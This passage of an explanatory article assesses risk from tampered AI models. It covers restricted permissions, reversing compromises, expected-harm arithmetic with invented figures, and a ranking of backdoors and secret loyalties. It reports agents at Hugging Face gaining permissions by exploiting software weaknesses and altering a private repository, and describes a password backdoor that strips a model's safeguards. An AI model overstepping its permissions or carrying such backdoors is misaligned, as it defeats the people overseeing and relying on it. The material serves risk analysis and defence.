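Restricted permissions reduce the harm that each copy can do, whatever its goals. If a coding agent can suggest changes but not release them, a person or another system has to accept each flaw. However, the agents at Hugging Face started with very few permissions and gained more by exploiting weaknesses in the software around them. They altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it. People also tend to loosen restrictions over time, because an agent that has to keep asking for permission is less useful.

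Quickly undoing a compromise works best when the model's effects end with the conversation. If a chatbot gives slanted shopping advice, its developer can restore the previous version within hours, as xAI did when it removed unauthorised lines from Grok's instructions. Reversal fails when the developer doesn't know which version is uncompromised, or when the effects have spread to other software or later models, or contributed to a change of government. Finding all the copies can also take time. OpenAI had shut down work on the family of research models behind the attack by 23 July, but found another saved version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

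### Putting difficulty and damage together

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability of success × damage if the attack succeeds

A harder attack can then carry a greater risk, as these invented figures show:

| Attack | Chance of success | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple alteration | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| A hundred times less likely to succeed, same damage | 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 |
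| A hundred times less likely, a hundred times the damage | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| A hundred times less likely, ten thousand times the damage | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |

Complexity reduces the risk only if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by a larger factor than the damage grows. In the last row, an attack is a hundred times less likely to succeed than the simple alteration, but the expected harm is a hundred times greater. Companies increase the possible damage when they give their models more users and wider permissions, so they may need stronger protection each year to keep the risk from rising.

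Multiplying the chance of success by the damage is harder in practice, because the two affect each other. Valuable targets attract stronger attackers. Banerjee and Aarne note that North Korea, for example, would have a much better reason to put a backdoor in an AI agent once the US government relied on it. They think criminals will mostly prefer ransomware and theft, which pay better for less work. The people who attempt the hardest alterations are therefore likely to be those with the largest budgets.

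Economists sometimes model a contest like this by comparing the two sides' efforts. If *b* is the attacker's effort and *s* is the strength of the defence, then

chance of success = *b* / (*b* + *s*)

With *b* = 1 and *s* = 9, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If the defence becomes a hundred times stronger, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if the prize also attracts an attacker who puts in a hundred times the effort, the chance returns to 10%, and a successful attack would now do far more damage.

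The easiest alterations may instead be the least harmful. Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks that merely make a model worse lowest, followed by constant bias, simple backdoors and finally broad secret loyalties, which are the hardest to install and the most dangerous. In that case, multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage would exaggerate the risk. Suppose that 99 attackers each have a 50% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and one has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion. The expected harm is $59.5 million. Multiplying the two averages, and then multiplying by the 100 attackers, gives about $544 million, because this method assigns the billion-dollar attack nearly the same chance of success as the others. Anyone estimating the risk should calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack separately and then add the results.

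One attack can make another easier. In the Forethought note, Davidson describes a backdoor that removes a model's safeguards when someone enters a password. He considers it the easiest of three attacks to carry out and much less worrying than a secret loyalty, though perhaps harder to defend against. But an insider could use a model with its safeguards removed to help install a secret loyalty in its successors.
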